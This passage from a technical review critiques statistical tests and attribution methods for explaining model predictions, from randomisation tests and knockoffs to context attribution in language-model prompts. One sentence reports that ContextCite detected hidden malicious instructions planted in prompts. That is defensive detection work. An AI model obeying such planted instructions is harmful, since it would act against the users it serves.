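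On the discontinuous model with independent features, the OSFT found more than twice as many of the important features as the IRT, with a hundredth of the draws. The share it found, 0.836, is close to the maximum, because a value from the distribution with a mean of 4 falls below 3 about 16% of the time. When that happens, its pair adds nothing before or after the redraw, so neither test can detect it.

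The IRT probably has lower power because it used only 100 draws. About 6.4% of all features are important and large enough to switch on their pair. Each redraw also has a 0.27% chance of switching the pair on, so over 100 redraws such a feature has a 76% chance of getting the smallest possible p-value. On average, about 4.9% of features reach that p-value and Benjamini–Hochberg requires 4.95%, so whether the IRT reported anything depended largely on chance. With 1,000 draws, a typical p-value for these features would have been about 0.004, and 2% of the features would have been enough.

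Both tests are nearly useless on the discontinuous model with correlated features, probably because of the replacement distribution. For the later features, its mean is a sum of many terms and often lies well beyond 3 or −3, so a redrawn value passes the threshold just as the original did and the output doesn't change. The low FDR in that column doesn't show that the tests work, since a test that finds no features has an FDR of zero.

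Burns and colleagues also compared the tests with six other methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and DeepLIFT (by Shrikumar and colleagues). None of these methods controls its error rate, so they selected the highest-scoring features and used the right answer to decide how many to select. Even with this help, the other methods had less power in most settings, though the best of them did about as well as the two tests on the network with independent features.

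The comparison still favours the new tests, because it defines importance by their own null hypothesis and gives them the exact Q. The network responds to every feature. A feature from the uninteresting distribution with a value of −2.5 adds 2.5 to the output, but reporting it counts as an error, while a feature from the other distribution with a value of 1.5 adds less and counts as important. Gradients had little chance of identifying the important features, since the sum of absolute values has a slope of 1 or −1 for every feature.

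### Photographs and film reviews

Burns and colleagues then applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 ImageNet photographs. They tested rectangular patches, filling each one by inpainting and recording the logit of the predicted class. At a target of 0.2, the OSFT selected 72 of the 222 patches chosen by hand (32%) and 50 of the 169 chosen by an object detector (30%).

Neither guarantee supports the target of 0.2 for these lists. The differences within a photograph share t, so they may not be independent. With 222 hand-chosen patches on 50 photographs, at least one photograph has five or more, so the bound for pooled inputs is at least 5 × 0.2 = 1, which guarantees nothing. For the detector's patches, at least one photograph has four, so the bound is at least 0.8. To guarantee 0.2 with five patches per photograph, Burns and colleagues would have had to run the test at 0.04,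 where it reports either no patches or at least 25.

The choice of logit also makes the sign of the difference less like a fair coin flip. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit on the intact photograph, so a random change to the image is more likely to lower that logit than to raise it. Even an irrelevant patch may therefore tend to have a positive difference. Testing a class chosen in advance would avoid this.

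The fill is another source of error, because each patch's difference depends on a single fill. An inpainter that rebuilds the object, as LaMa rebuilt the rose hips, makes an important patch look irrelevant, while a visible flaw in the fill can make a background patch look important. An inpainter that always produces the same fill for the same gap doesn't provide random draws, so the argument about signs has no basis. Burns and colleagues report a failure on a photograph of an airship. They also found that the selections had an overlap of 0.749 under one-pixel shifts, so even a barely visible change can alter which patches the test reports.

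For text, they tested a classifier based on BERT, a language model, that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The OSFT examined 95,518 words and selected about 4% of them, or roughly 3,800. The pooled bound is even weaker here. One of the reviews they print has 77 words, and if the test covers them all, the bound exceeds 1 at any target above 0.013 and is more than 15 at a target of 0.2.

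Burns and colleagues judge the selected patches and words by whether they "intuitively explain" the predictions. Nobody knows which of these the classifiers used, so the experiments can't show what the actual FDR was. If it was 0.2, about 14 of the 72 patches chosen by hand would be false discoveries.

### Typical values and tiny effects

A small p-value is easy to mistake for evidence that the model relies on a feature. Take the model

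f(x) = x₁ + 0.001·x₂

where Q is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both features, and the input is (0, 5). The output depends almost entirely on x₁. But 0 is the most typical value x₁ could have, so about half the redraws give a higher output and its p-value is about 0.5. Redrawing x₂ changes the output by only about 0.005, but practically every redraw lowers it, because 5 is an extreme value. With K = 100 its p-value is 1/101. At a target of 0.2 the IRT reports x₂ and not x₁.

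Both answers are correct for the null hypothesis, which concerns the effect of this particular value. A doctor whose patient has average blood pressure might reasonably accept that blood pressure explains nothing unusual about the prediction, but an auditor would be misled if they concluded that the model doesn't use blood pressure. In the earlier example with f = x₁ and two binary features that agree 90% of the time, the IRT gives feature 1 a p-value of about 0.9 at the input (1, 1), although feature 1 is the only feature the model uses.

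More draws make it easier for even a tiny effect to reach a very small p-value, because a p-value does not measure the size of the change. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) show that in *SHAP-XRT*, a related test that includes the IRT as a special case, any positive mean effect gets the smallest possible p-value if each statistic averages over enough samples. The OSFT gives some protection by ranking features by the size of the difference, but if there are few negative differences, its threshold can fall low enough to admit tiny positive ones.

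A user can notice both problems from what the IRT already computes. In the example, the average fall in the output is 0.005 for x₂, so its effect is negligible. The standard deviation of the redrawn outputs is 1 for x₁ and 0.001 for x₂, so the model responds far more to x₁. Reporting the average fall and the standard deviation beside each p-value would take no extra runs.

A more basic difficulty is that the test makes sense only if Q leaves out something that real inputs contain. If Q were exactly the distribution of the feature given the rest of the input, the observed value would itself be a draw from Q. The null hypothesis that the two sides have the same distribution would then be true for every feature of every real input, and every discovery would be false. In the synthetic data, Q left out the distribution with a mean of 4, and for photographs Burns and colleagues regard inpainting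 as a stand-in for background. A better generative model would make prediction difference analysis more exact but could make every IRT discovery false.

Redundant features also remain a problem, because both tests hold the rest of the input fixed. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1), every redraw of a single feature ties with the original output, so both p-values are 1. Testing the two as a group can help if their values are unusual, but the user has to think of testing that pair. If each feature is 1 in only 2% of draws, redrawing both gives an output of 1 about 4% of the time, and the p-value for the pair is about 0.05.

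## Other randomisation tests and the hypotheses they test

The null hypothesis of the IRT concerns one value in one input. Other tests follow nearly the same procedure, redrawing a feature and ranking the original result among the new ones, but their rejections mean different things. Depending on the test, a rejection can support one of three claims:

- About the world: the feature carries information about the true label that the other features lack.
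- About the model: over a whole dataset, the predictions depend on the feature or get worse without it.
- About one prediction: the feature's value in this input changes the distribution of the output.

### Information about the true label

The conditional randomization test (CRT), which *Panning for Gold* introduced, addresses the first claim. Its null hypothesis is that the label is independent of feature j given the other features. The test works on a whole table of labelled examples:

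1. Compute a statistic for the strength of the link between feature j and the label, such as the feature's coefficient in a lasso fitted to the table.
2. Redraw the whole column. Each row gets a value from the distribution of feature j given that row's other features, without regard to the label.
3. Refit the model and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times and compute the p-value as in the IRT, from the number of redraws that match or exceed the original statistic.

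If the null hypothesis is true, the original column is another such draw, so the p-value is valid. The drawback is that each redraw requires refitting the model, which means 49,900 fits for 100 features with 499 redraws each.

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) introduces a test, the HRT, that trains a model only once, on part of the data, and uses its average loss on the rest as the statistic. Each redraw of the feature's values then requires only new predictions, and the p-value is calculated from the number of redraws whose loss is no higher than the original. The loss must be measured on held-out data because a model partly memorises its training examples and would do better on their original values even if the feature were irrelevant. A bad model makes real links harder to detect but does not invalidate the p-value.

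In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and the two binary features agree 90% of the time. If the label always equals feature 2, the model is right 90% of the time while using the wrong feature. The HRT will usually report neither feature. Redrawing feature 1 given feature 2 leaves the accuracy at about 90%, and the test is right not to report feature 1, because it adds no information about the label once feature 2 is known. Redrawing feature 2 never changes the model's output, so its p-value is 1. A feature that the HRT doesn't report may therefore still determine the label, or be the only feature the model uses.

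Model-X knockoffs test the same null hypothesis without refitting or holding out data. Without looking at the labels, the user generates an artificial copy of every feature such that swapping any features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The user then trains one model on the originals and copies together and measures how much more it relies on each feature than on its copy. For an irrelevant feature, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the knockoff threshold, which the OSFT also uses, controls the FDR.

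The user has to plan for knockoffs before training. Tansey and colleagues note that every later prediction needs copies too, and that doubling the number of inputs may affect the model's performance. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain in *Semi-knockoffs* that a user can't simply take a finished model, replace one feature with its copy and compare the losses, because the resulting scores would violate the same swapping condition that the OSFT violates.

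### The effect of a wrong replacement distribution

The CRT and the HRT guarantee valid p-values only if the replacements come from the exact conditional distribution, and knockoffs need the joint distribution of all the features. Users nearly always have to estimate these distributions, and even a small error can matter.

In the example above, feature 1 is irrelevant to the label given feature 2, so a test at the 5% level should report it at most 5% of the time. Suppose the user runs the HRT on 100 held-out examples with many redraws, but estimates that the features agree 85% of the time when the true rate is 90%. The model's accuracy then averages 85% on redrawn data, so its accuracy of around 90% on the original data looks unusually high. The test reports feature 1 about 32% of the time. With 1,000 examples, this rises to more than 99%, because more data make the error in the replacement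 distribution easier to detect. Marginal sampling lowers the accuracy on redrawn data to about 50% and produces a false discovery almost every time, even with 100 examples.

Tansey and colleagues try to protect against such errors by estimating the conditional distribution many times on resampled data. A redraw that counts against a discovery gets a weight near the top of the range of estimates, and one that favours a discovery gets a weight near the bottom. This raises the p-value but sacrifices some power. It would not help if every estimate left out the same dependence. Tansey and colleagues also cite a proof that testing conditional independence is essentially impossible without some assumption about the joint distribution.

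A better generative model thus makes the CRT and HRT more reliable, but it could make every IRT discovery false. Even an exact redraw destroys a feature's link with the label, so the CRT still has a difference to detect, whereas the IRT does not use the label.

### SHAP-XRT and the Shapley value

Teneggi and colleagues extend the IRT to the sets of features that enter the Shapley value. Let C be a set of features that doesn't include j, and let F(C) be the model's output when the features in C keep their values and conditional sampling supplies the rest. The null hypothesis of their test, SHAP-XRT, is that F(C ∪ {j}) and F(C) have the same distribution. The test proceeds as follows:

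1. Keep C and j, draw the other features L times and run the model on each draw. Summarise the L outputs in one number t, such as their average.
2. Keep only C, draw the other features L times and compute the same summary.
3. Repeat step 2 K times and compute the p-value as in the IRT, by counting the summaries that are at least as large as t.

The choice of C changes what a rejection means. Suppose f = x₁, the input is (1, 1) and j is feature 2. If C is empty, keeping feature 2 makes an output of 1 more likely, so the null hypothesis is false. If C contains feature 1, the output is always 1 and the null hypothesis is true. A rejection for a small C therefore doesn't show that the model uses feature j, for the same reason that conditional Shapley values don't.

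When C contains every feature except j, nothing is left to draw in step 1, so t equals f(x) and the procedure becomes the IRT. But the null hypothesis now compares a fixed number with a varying output. It can be true only if every plausible value of feature j gives exactly f(x), so it is false whenever the model responds to the feature over those values. A single redraw that changes the output is enough to disprove it, so no p-value is needed.

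The p-value, however, is small only if few redrawn outputs are at least as large as f(x). For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the null hypothesis for feature 1 is false because 10% of redraws give 0, yet the p-value is 0.9, the same as the IRT's. More draws would not lower it, because the other 90% of redraws tie with the original. Burns and colleagues avoid this mismatch by treating the original input as random too, so their null hypothesis can be true even if the model uses the feature.

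### What a Shapley contribution says about the p-value

Let γ be feature j's contribution to one set C in the Shapley value, which is the average of F(C ∪ {j}) minus the average of F(C). For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, Teneggi and colleagues prove two bounds on the average p-value when L is 1:

average p ≤ 1 − γK/(K + 1)

average p ≥ (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1), if γ is negative

With many draws these become 1 − γ and γ². At the 5% level, a contribution above 0.95 guarantees an average p-value below 0.05, and one below −0.22 guarantees an average above 0.05. A contribution between these limits does not determine whether the average is above or below 0.05. Most contributions fall in this range, since a feature would have to move the probability almost from 0 to 1 to exceed the upper limit.

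A simpler argument gives a better lower limit. The difference between the two outputs is never less than −1, so if the contribution (its average) is γ, the difference is zero or negative with probability at least −γ. The average p-value is at least that probability, so it exceeds 0.05 whenever the contribution is below −0.05. The upper limit cannot be improved, because a difference of 1 in 95% of runs and 0 in the others gives a contribution of 0.95 and an average p-value of 0.05.

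The bounds also apply only to the average p-value, so they do not justify Teneggi and colleagues' conclusion that a user should not expect to reject the null hypothesis when the contribution is strongly negative. Suppose the output is 0.91 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest when feature j is kept, and almost always 0.90 when it is not, because the observed value of j is rare. The contribution is about −0.26, yet about 70% of runs give a small p-value.

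They illustrate the theory with a ResNet18 network that detects trophozoites, a type of infected cell, in images of blood smears. They divide each image into quadrants, so that each quadrant has only eight contributions. In an image with one infected cell, the quadrant containing that cell has a Shapley value near 1 and all eight of its p-values are near 0. In another image, two quadrants contain infected cells and each has a Shapley value of about 0.5. They report that half the tests for one of these quadrants reject, namely those in which the other infected quadrant is hidden, as in the OR problem.

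The test of whether a feature matters for at least one set doubles the weighted average of the feature's p-values. In the second image this combined test fails to reject its null hypothesis, although the hypothesis is clearly false, because the large p-values keep the average high. The experiment illustrates the bounds more than it serves as a statistical test. It fills hidden quadrants with the average training image instead of random draws, so any rise in the output gives the smallest possible p-value.

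### Betting against a null hypothesis

Users often care more about concepts, such as stripes or water, than about patches of pixels. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test such concepts in classifiers built on vision-language models, which represent images and phrases as vectors in the same space. The dot product of an image's vector with a phrase's vector measures how much of the concept the image contains. There are three tests:

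- SKIT (sequential kernelized independence testing) has the null hypothesis that predictions over a population of images are independent of the concept.
- The null hypothesis of c-SKIT is that they are independent of it given the other concepts.
- For a single image, x-SKIT applies the null hypothesis of SHAP-XRT, with concepts in place of features.

All three work as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it in each round. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore rejects at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20. This would take 17 rounds if each round multiplied the wealth by 1.2, and 32 rounds if each multiplied it by 1.1.

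Each bet in SKIT compares two images with the same pair after their values for the concept are swapped, so this test needs no generative model. The other two tests need a conditional sampler, which Teneggi and Sulam estimate from the data. To control the false discovery rate under any dependence between the concepts, they raise the wealth required for a rejection. With 20 concepts and a target rate of 0.05, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133.

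x-SKIT ranks concepts by how quickly its tests reject, since p-values do not measure the size of an effect. Rejection speed does not measure it directly either, because the test scales its comparison to the typical distance between observations. It therefore responds to a shift in the output relative to the output's spread, and a tiny but very consistent shift can lead to a quick rejection.

On photographs of animals, SKIT and c-SKIT ranked concepts more consistently across eight vision-language models than a method that fits a linear model to the concepts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement between models was 0.50 for SKIT, 0.46 for c-SKIT and 0.36 for the linear method, with a spread of about 0.2 around each. Agreement between models does not show that a ranking is right. For individual photographs of birds, x-SKIT's selections matched human annotations of which features were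 present, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. That test took its concept values from the same annotations, which would not be available in ordinary use.

Another experiment shows that a user could easily misread a rejection. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in images where the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. The test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes, except in images without orange threes, where the data contained no such link. They argue that a saliency map misses this dependence, since Grad-CAM highlighted only the red threes. But a network that counted red threes perfectly and never used the green fives would give the same result. The test correctly detects that the two numbers are related, and Grad-CAM may still correctly show which digits the network uses.

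### Recent tests of conditional independence

Several papers from 2026 try to make conditional independence tests easier to use with modern models. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) uses TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that can predict the distribution of any column from the others. One TabPFN model predicts the label and another generates replacements for the feature under test. The statistic is the average log-probability of the true labels on held-out rows. The p-values are valid in finite samples if TabPFN's conditional distribution is exact, which nobody can guarantee for a real table.

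The test found every relevant feature in eight of the 11 kinds of simulated data. At a nominal error rate of 5%, it wrongly reported 10% of the irrelevant features in one dataset and 7% in another, and Salem suggests that imperfect conditional distributions were the cause. Those rates are only two errors in 20 tests and one in 15, so chance is enough to explain them. The test also never detected the relevant feature in a dataset where the other feature was almost a copy of it. Redrawing a feature hardly changes its value in that case, which makes detection difficult, but the test had full power on another dataset with the same kind of near-copy, so the near-copy can't be the whole explanation.

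*Semi-knockoffs* removes the need to hold out data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues redraw the feature twice, once from the other features alone and once from the other features and the label, and compare the model's losses on the two versions. If the feature is irrelevant given the others, the label adds no information about it, so the two versions are equally likely to have the lower loss. If the feature is relevant, the second version tends to be closer to the real value and to have the lower loss. Because both versions are redrawn, the scores don't share an original output, as they do in the OSFT, and the signs for irrelevant features are independent coin flips.

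The method guarantees valid p-values and FDR control for any model, assuming the user knows two averages for each feature, one given the other features and one given the label as well. In practice, the user has to estimate these averages by regression. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that for irrelevant features the two kinds of redraw become more alike as the data grow, if the regressions are regularised and the model is smooth enough. It is still a conjecture that the signs then behave as the guarantee requires, although their simulations support it. With 300 examples and 50 features, their test was clearly more powerful than the HRT, which has to set some of the examples aside.

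Researchers who keep collecting data face another problem, because an ordinary p-value is no longer valid if they look at the result and then decide to continue. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, apply betting to the CRT. For a loss between 0 and 1, each new example multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ · (loss with the feature redrawn − loss with the original)

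where λ is the share of the wealth at stake. At λ = 0.5, an example that the model gets right only with the original value multiplies the wealth by 1.5. The researcher can stop at any time. A rival formula is closer to the best possible bet in theory, but Reyero-Lobo and colleagues show that this simpler one can gain evidence faster when the feature's effect is weak. Both assume a known conditional distribution, and an estimated one again raises the rate of false positives.

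### AICO: testing the model without a generative model

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) avoids conditional sampling by testing a claim about the model. It replaces a feature with a fixed reference value, such as its average, and records the change in the model's loss on each held-out example. The null hypothesis is that the median change is zero or negative, meaning that replacing the feature does not make the typical prediction worse.

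The test only counts how many changes are positive. If the median is zero, each change is positive with probability 1/2. With 100 examples, a test at the 5% level rejects if at least 59 changes are positive. If 58 are positive, it rejects with a probability of about a quarter, which brings the maximum false positive rate to exactly 5%. This guarantee requires independent examples with true labels and changes that follow a continuous distribution with a single median. It does not depend on how the features are distributed.

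An unrealistic reference value therefore affects AICO differently from the CRT. AICO's p-value remains valid because its null hypothesis refers to that value, but the claim is about inputs that may never occur. In the earlier example, where the label equals feature 2 and the model is f = x₁, AICO would correctly detect that the model's accuracy depends on feature 1. It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that the label depends on feature 1 given the other features, which is what the CRT tests.

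Giesecke and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant features. In ten trials at the 5% level, both AICO and the HRT found all 12 relevant features every time. AICO reported no irrelevant features, while the HRT reported 4 out of a possible 70, about as many as expected at a 5% error rate. AICO was more than a thousand times faster because it doesn't need to learn conditional distributions.

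A version of knockoffs that models the features as Gaussian made 21 false selections. Some of the features were binary or counts, so the Gaussian model was wrong. The comparison must also have used a looser threshold than the one described for the OSFT, which selects either no features or at least 20 at a target of 0.05. The false selections therefore can't be attributed to the Gaussian model alone.

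Because AICO tests the median, it can miss a feature that matters for fewer than half of the examples, however much it matters for those. Giesecke and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts credit-card default from the records of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. Payment history had by far the largest effects, but sex, age and marital status were also significant at the 1% level. For sex, the reference value is the opposite of the recorded one, so this means that recording the opposite sex makes the typical prediction worse. Education was not significant overall, but in a separate test on unmarried cardholders it was significant at the 5% level, though not at 1%. Such subgroup tests can reveal effects that don't show up in the overall median, but a user who tries many subgroups has to correct for the number of tests.

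## Removing words from the input of language models

A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, but most language models accept text of any length, so the user can delete a word without replacing it. However, the deletion may make the text ungrammatical, as when "It's a masterpiece" loses its last word, or reverse its meaning, as when "not bad" loses "not".

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describe how deleting words could distort attribution scores by making the text ungrammatical. Suppose a classifier of film reviews labels ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from a positive review would then change the label, so almost every word would look important. Deleting a word from a negative review would leave the label unchanged, so no word would look important.

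### Deleting, blanking and resampling a word

One of Harbecke and Alt's examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labels negative. To score "forced", a user can delete the word, replace it with the token for unknown words, or draw replacements from a language model given the rest of the sentence.

Deletion and the unknown-word token both give "forced" a low score, because the other words are negative enough. Resampling gives it a high one. Harbecke and Alt drew 100 replacements from BERT, the language model behind the film-review classifier in the OSFT experiment, which learned to fill in masked words during its training. These are some of the most frequent replacements:

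| Replacement for "forced" | Draws out of 100 | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.0001 |
| old | 2 | 1.00 |

The 16 most frequent replacements account for 43 of the draws, and the average probability of "negative" over those 43 is 0.55. For the original sentence it was almost 1, so "forced" would score about 0.45 on these draws.

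The resampling score for "forced" is high because the replacements "warm" and "beautiful" add positive evidence of their own. The classifier did not need "forced" to recognise a negative review, since the other words were enough when it was deleted. Deletion tests whether the review would still be classified as negative without the word, while resampling measures how much it mattered that the critic wrote this word instead of another plausible one.

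### Input marginalisation and OLM

Harbecke and Alt call their method OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. Kim, Yi and colleagues proposed nearly the same method that year in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020). Like prediction difference analysis, both methods estimate the prediction without a word by averaging the predictions for possible replacements, weighted by their probability, but they take these probabilities from a language model. The language model, BERT, uses the whole remaining sentence, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues' Gaussian used only a narrow border of pixels.

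OLM subtracts the classifier's average probability across replacement words from its original probability, whereas input marginalisation, by Kim and colleagues, compares the two using the weight of evidence. Computing the average exactly would take more than 30,000 runs of the classifier for each word in the input, one for every entry in BERT's vocabulary. Input marginalisation therefore leaves out replacements with a probability of 10⁻⁵ or less and rescales the remaining probabilities, while OLM averages over randomly drawn replacements.

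Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with blank tokens using the review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which gives the comma a score of 2.5 bits of evidence. BERT's candidates for the same position include "a", which gives 0.977, and "not", which gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the classifier's average output, weighted by BERT's probabilities, by about 0.001. If the remaining candidates leave the output unchanged, the comma's score using this average is 0.07 bits.

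The same thing happened across many film reviews, where words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. Kim and colleagues also replaced up to a fifth of each review's words with samples from BERT, starting with the highest-scoring words, and averaged the probability that remained. This average, for which lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.528 for the padding token and 0.517 for the unknown-word token.

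Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that this last test favours input marginalisation, because the test and the method both use BERT to replace words. They added plain deletion to the comparison. Input marginalisation did better than deletion when the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions (0.492 against 0.507, where lower is better), but worse when the test deleted the words (0.473 against 0.424). They then retrained the classifier on reviews without the top-ranked words, to avoid testing it on text unlike its training data. Deletion was significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference.

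Pham and colleagues give two reasons why realistic replacements didn't help. The first is that deleting a single word does little damage, lowering accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points on three datasets. LIME, which deletes about half the words at once, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling LIME's gaps with words predicted by BERT improved its rankings slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, although the rankings agreed no better with the words people had highlighted.

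The second reason is that predictable words always score near zero. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the average comes almost entirely from the original sentence. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. They call this a theoretical flaw, but conditional sampling treats every predictable feature this way. This is still a problem for anyone who wants to know which words the classifier uses, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

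Harbecke and Alt measured how far OLM's scores differ from those of deletion. The average correlation between the two was 0.60 for a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for a film review classifier and 0.25 for a classifier that judges grammar. The low figure for grammar is unsurprising, because deletion often creates the kind of error this classifier looks for. They did not test whether OLM's scores are more accurate, and they say that no general way to evaluate explanations exists. They also warn that a language model can produce replacements that are ungrammatical or make no sense for the task.

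### Passages in a prompt

A chatbot that answers questions about documents receives the documents in its prompt. The natural features are then passages, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. The output is a text, so the user needs a number that describes it, and the usual choice is the log-probability of the response the model has already given. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the response is the sum over its tokens. The leave-one-out score of passage sᵢ is

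score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

where R is the response, C the set of passages and Q the question. The model doesn't write a new response. The user feeds it the old one and computes how probable it is without the passage. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that removing the passage makes the response ten times less probable. To explain one sentence of the response, the user adds up only that sentence's tokens.

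Removing each of n passages in turn takes n + 1 passes through the model, one for the full prompt and one for each removal. It also requires the probability the model assigns to a given text, which companies that offer a model only through an online interface typically don't provide, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026).

Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is removed, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. They also note that statements in the response can depend on each other. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", removing the passage with the birth date may hardly affect the second sentence's score,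 because that sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test.

Attributing a statement to a passage can mean two easily confused things: that the passage caused the model to make the statement, or that it supports the statement. If the model misreads a passage, the passage can cause a statement that it doesn't support. Removing passages measures their causal effect, so it can find the misread passage, while a search for supporting text might find nothing.

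### Fitting a sparse model to random removals

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, removes many passages at once:

1. Remove each passage with probability 1/2 and compute the probability of the original response.
2. Repeat this with new random choices, for example 32 times in total.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a lasso that predicts them from which passages were present.

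The coefficients are the attribution scores. This is essentially LIME with equal weight for every altered prompt.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Unlike ordinary regression, the lasso can estimate 98 coefficients from 32 observations if most of the coefficients are zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. If k of d passages matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log d, so a longer prompt requires few extra runs unless the response also depends on more passages.

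ContextCite was tested on question answering and summarisation with two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, removing its top-ranked sentences reduced the log-probability of the response at least as much as removing those chosen by attention weights, gradients, text similarity or leave-one-out scores. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores when only one sentence is removed, because they measure exactly that effect, but ContextCite can do better when several sentences are removed together. In another test, where prompts contained hidden malicious instructions, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

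The linear fit was less accurate when the features were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. They advise users to hold back a few of the random removals and check how well the fitted model predicts their effects.

### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts to approximate the leave-one-out score with less computation. Its target model was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

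The first is caching. These models process text from left to right, so their internal values for a passage don't depend on the text after it. If the user removes the tenth passage, the stored values for the first nine are still correct. Reusing them saves about half of the computation in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice. Apart from rounding errors, the scores don't change.

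Hierarchical search scores whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. For a prompt with 50 paragraphs of five sentences each, scoring every sentence exactly takes 251 passes. Scoring the paragraphs takes 51, and if the user keeps the top five, scoring their 25 sentences takes another 26 passes over a prompt a tenth as long. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

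A smaller model from the same family can also score the passages, by estimating how probable the large model's response is with and without each one. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the large model, and scores from a model with 1 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.88. A more careful version uses the small model to discard passages and the large one to score the rest. The ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model.

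Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast, or about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues mainly judged accuracy by agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, so good results don't show that those scores are a good explanation.

### How many calls are enough?

None of these shortcuts has a guaranteed accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that, under one condition, the number of calls to the model needn't grow with the length of the prompt at all. To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to ε, their algorithm needs on the order of

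√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls. Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many. They also prove that no algorithm limited to the same kinds of calls can do better by more than a constant factor.

The algorithm replaces deletion with a continuous variable wᵢ for each passage, ranging from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Intermediate values weaken the model's attention to the passage. The output is then a smooth function of these variables, so a Taylor series can approximate it. One backward pass gives the exact first-order effect of every passage. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms by changing all the variables together in random directions, then computes exact values for the passages whose estimates are least certain.

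The condition is called stability. Let T⁽ʳ⁾ contain all the Taylor coefficients of order r, and let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The output is stable if

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, for instance, the limits for the first three orders are α/4, α/16 and α/64. High-order effects must therefore fade quickly, even when added up over all the passages.

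Little is known yet about whether real prompts meet this condition. Liaw and colleagues tried one prompt with 12 passages on a model with a billion parameters. They computed the exact value for the passage containing the answer and left that passage out of the random estimates. For the other 11, the coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that removing the 12 passages one by one might have been faster. The calls also take more compute than ordinary passes, because they include derivatives, and the user needs access to the model's weights.

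### Two passages that state the same fact

Even exact leave-one-out scores fail if two passages contain the answer, as in the OR example, because the model can use either one. Reports often repeat a figure from a chart in the text and again in a summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a benchmark of questions about long documents and found that for 19.5% of the questions, a required fact also appeared outside the location listed as correct.

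They then selected questions that had such copies and that a model had answered correctly. They covered the listed location first and then every known copy. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Listed location covered | All copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 |

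Between 41% and 56% of the answers changed only when every copy of the fact was removed. A user who covered only the listed location would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Each row is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect is large in all four models.

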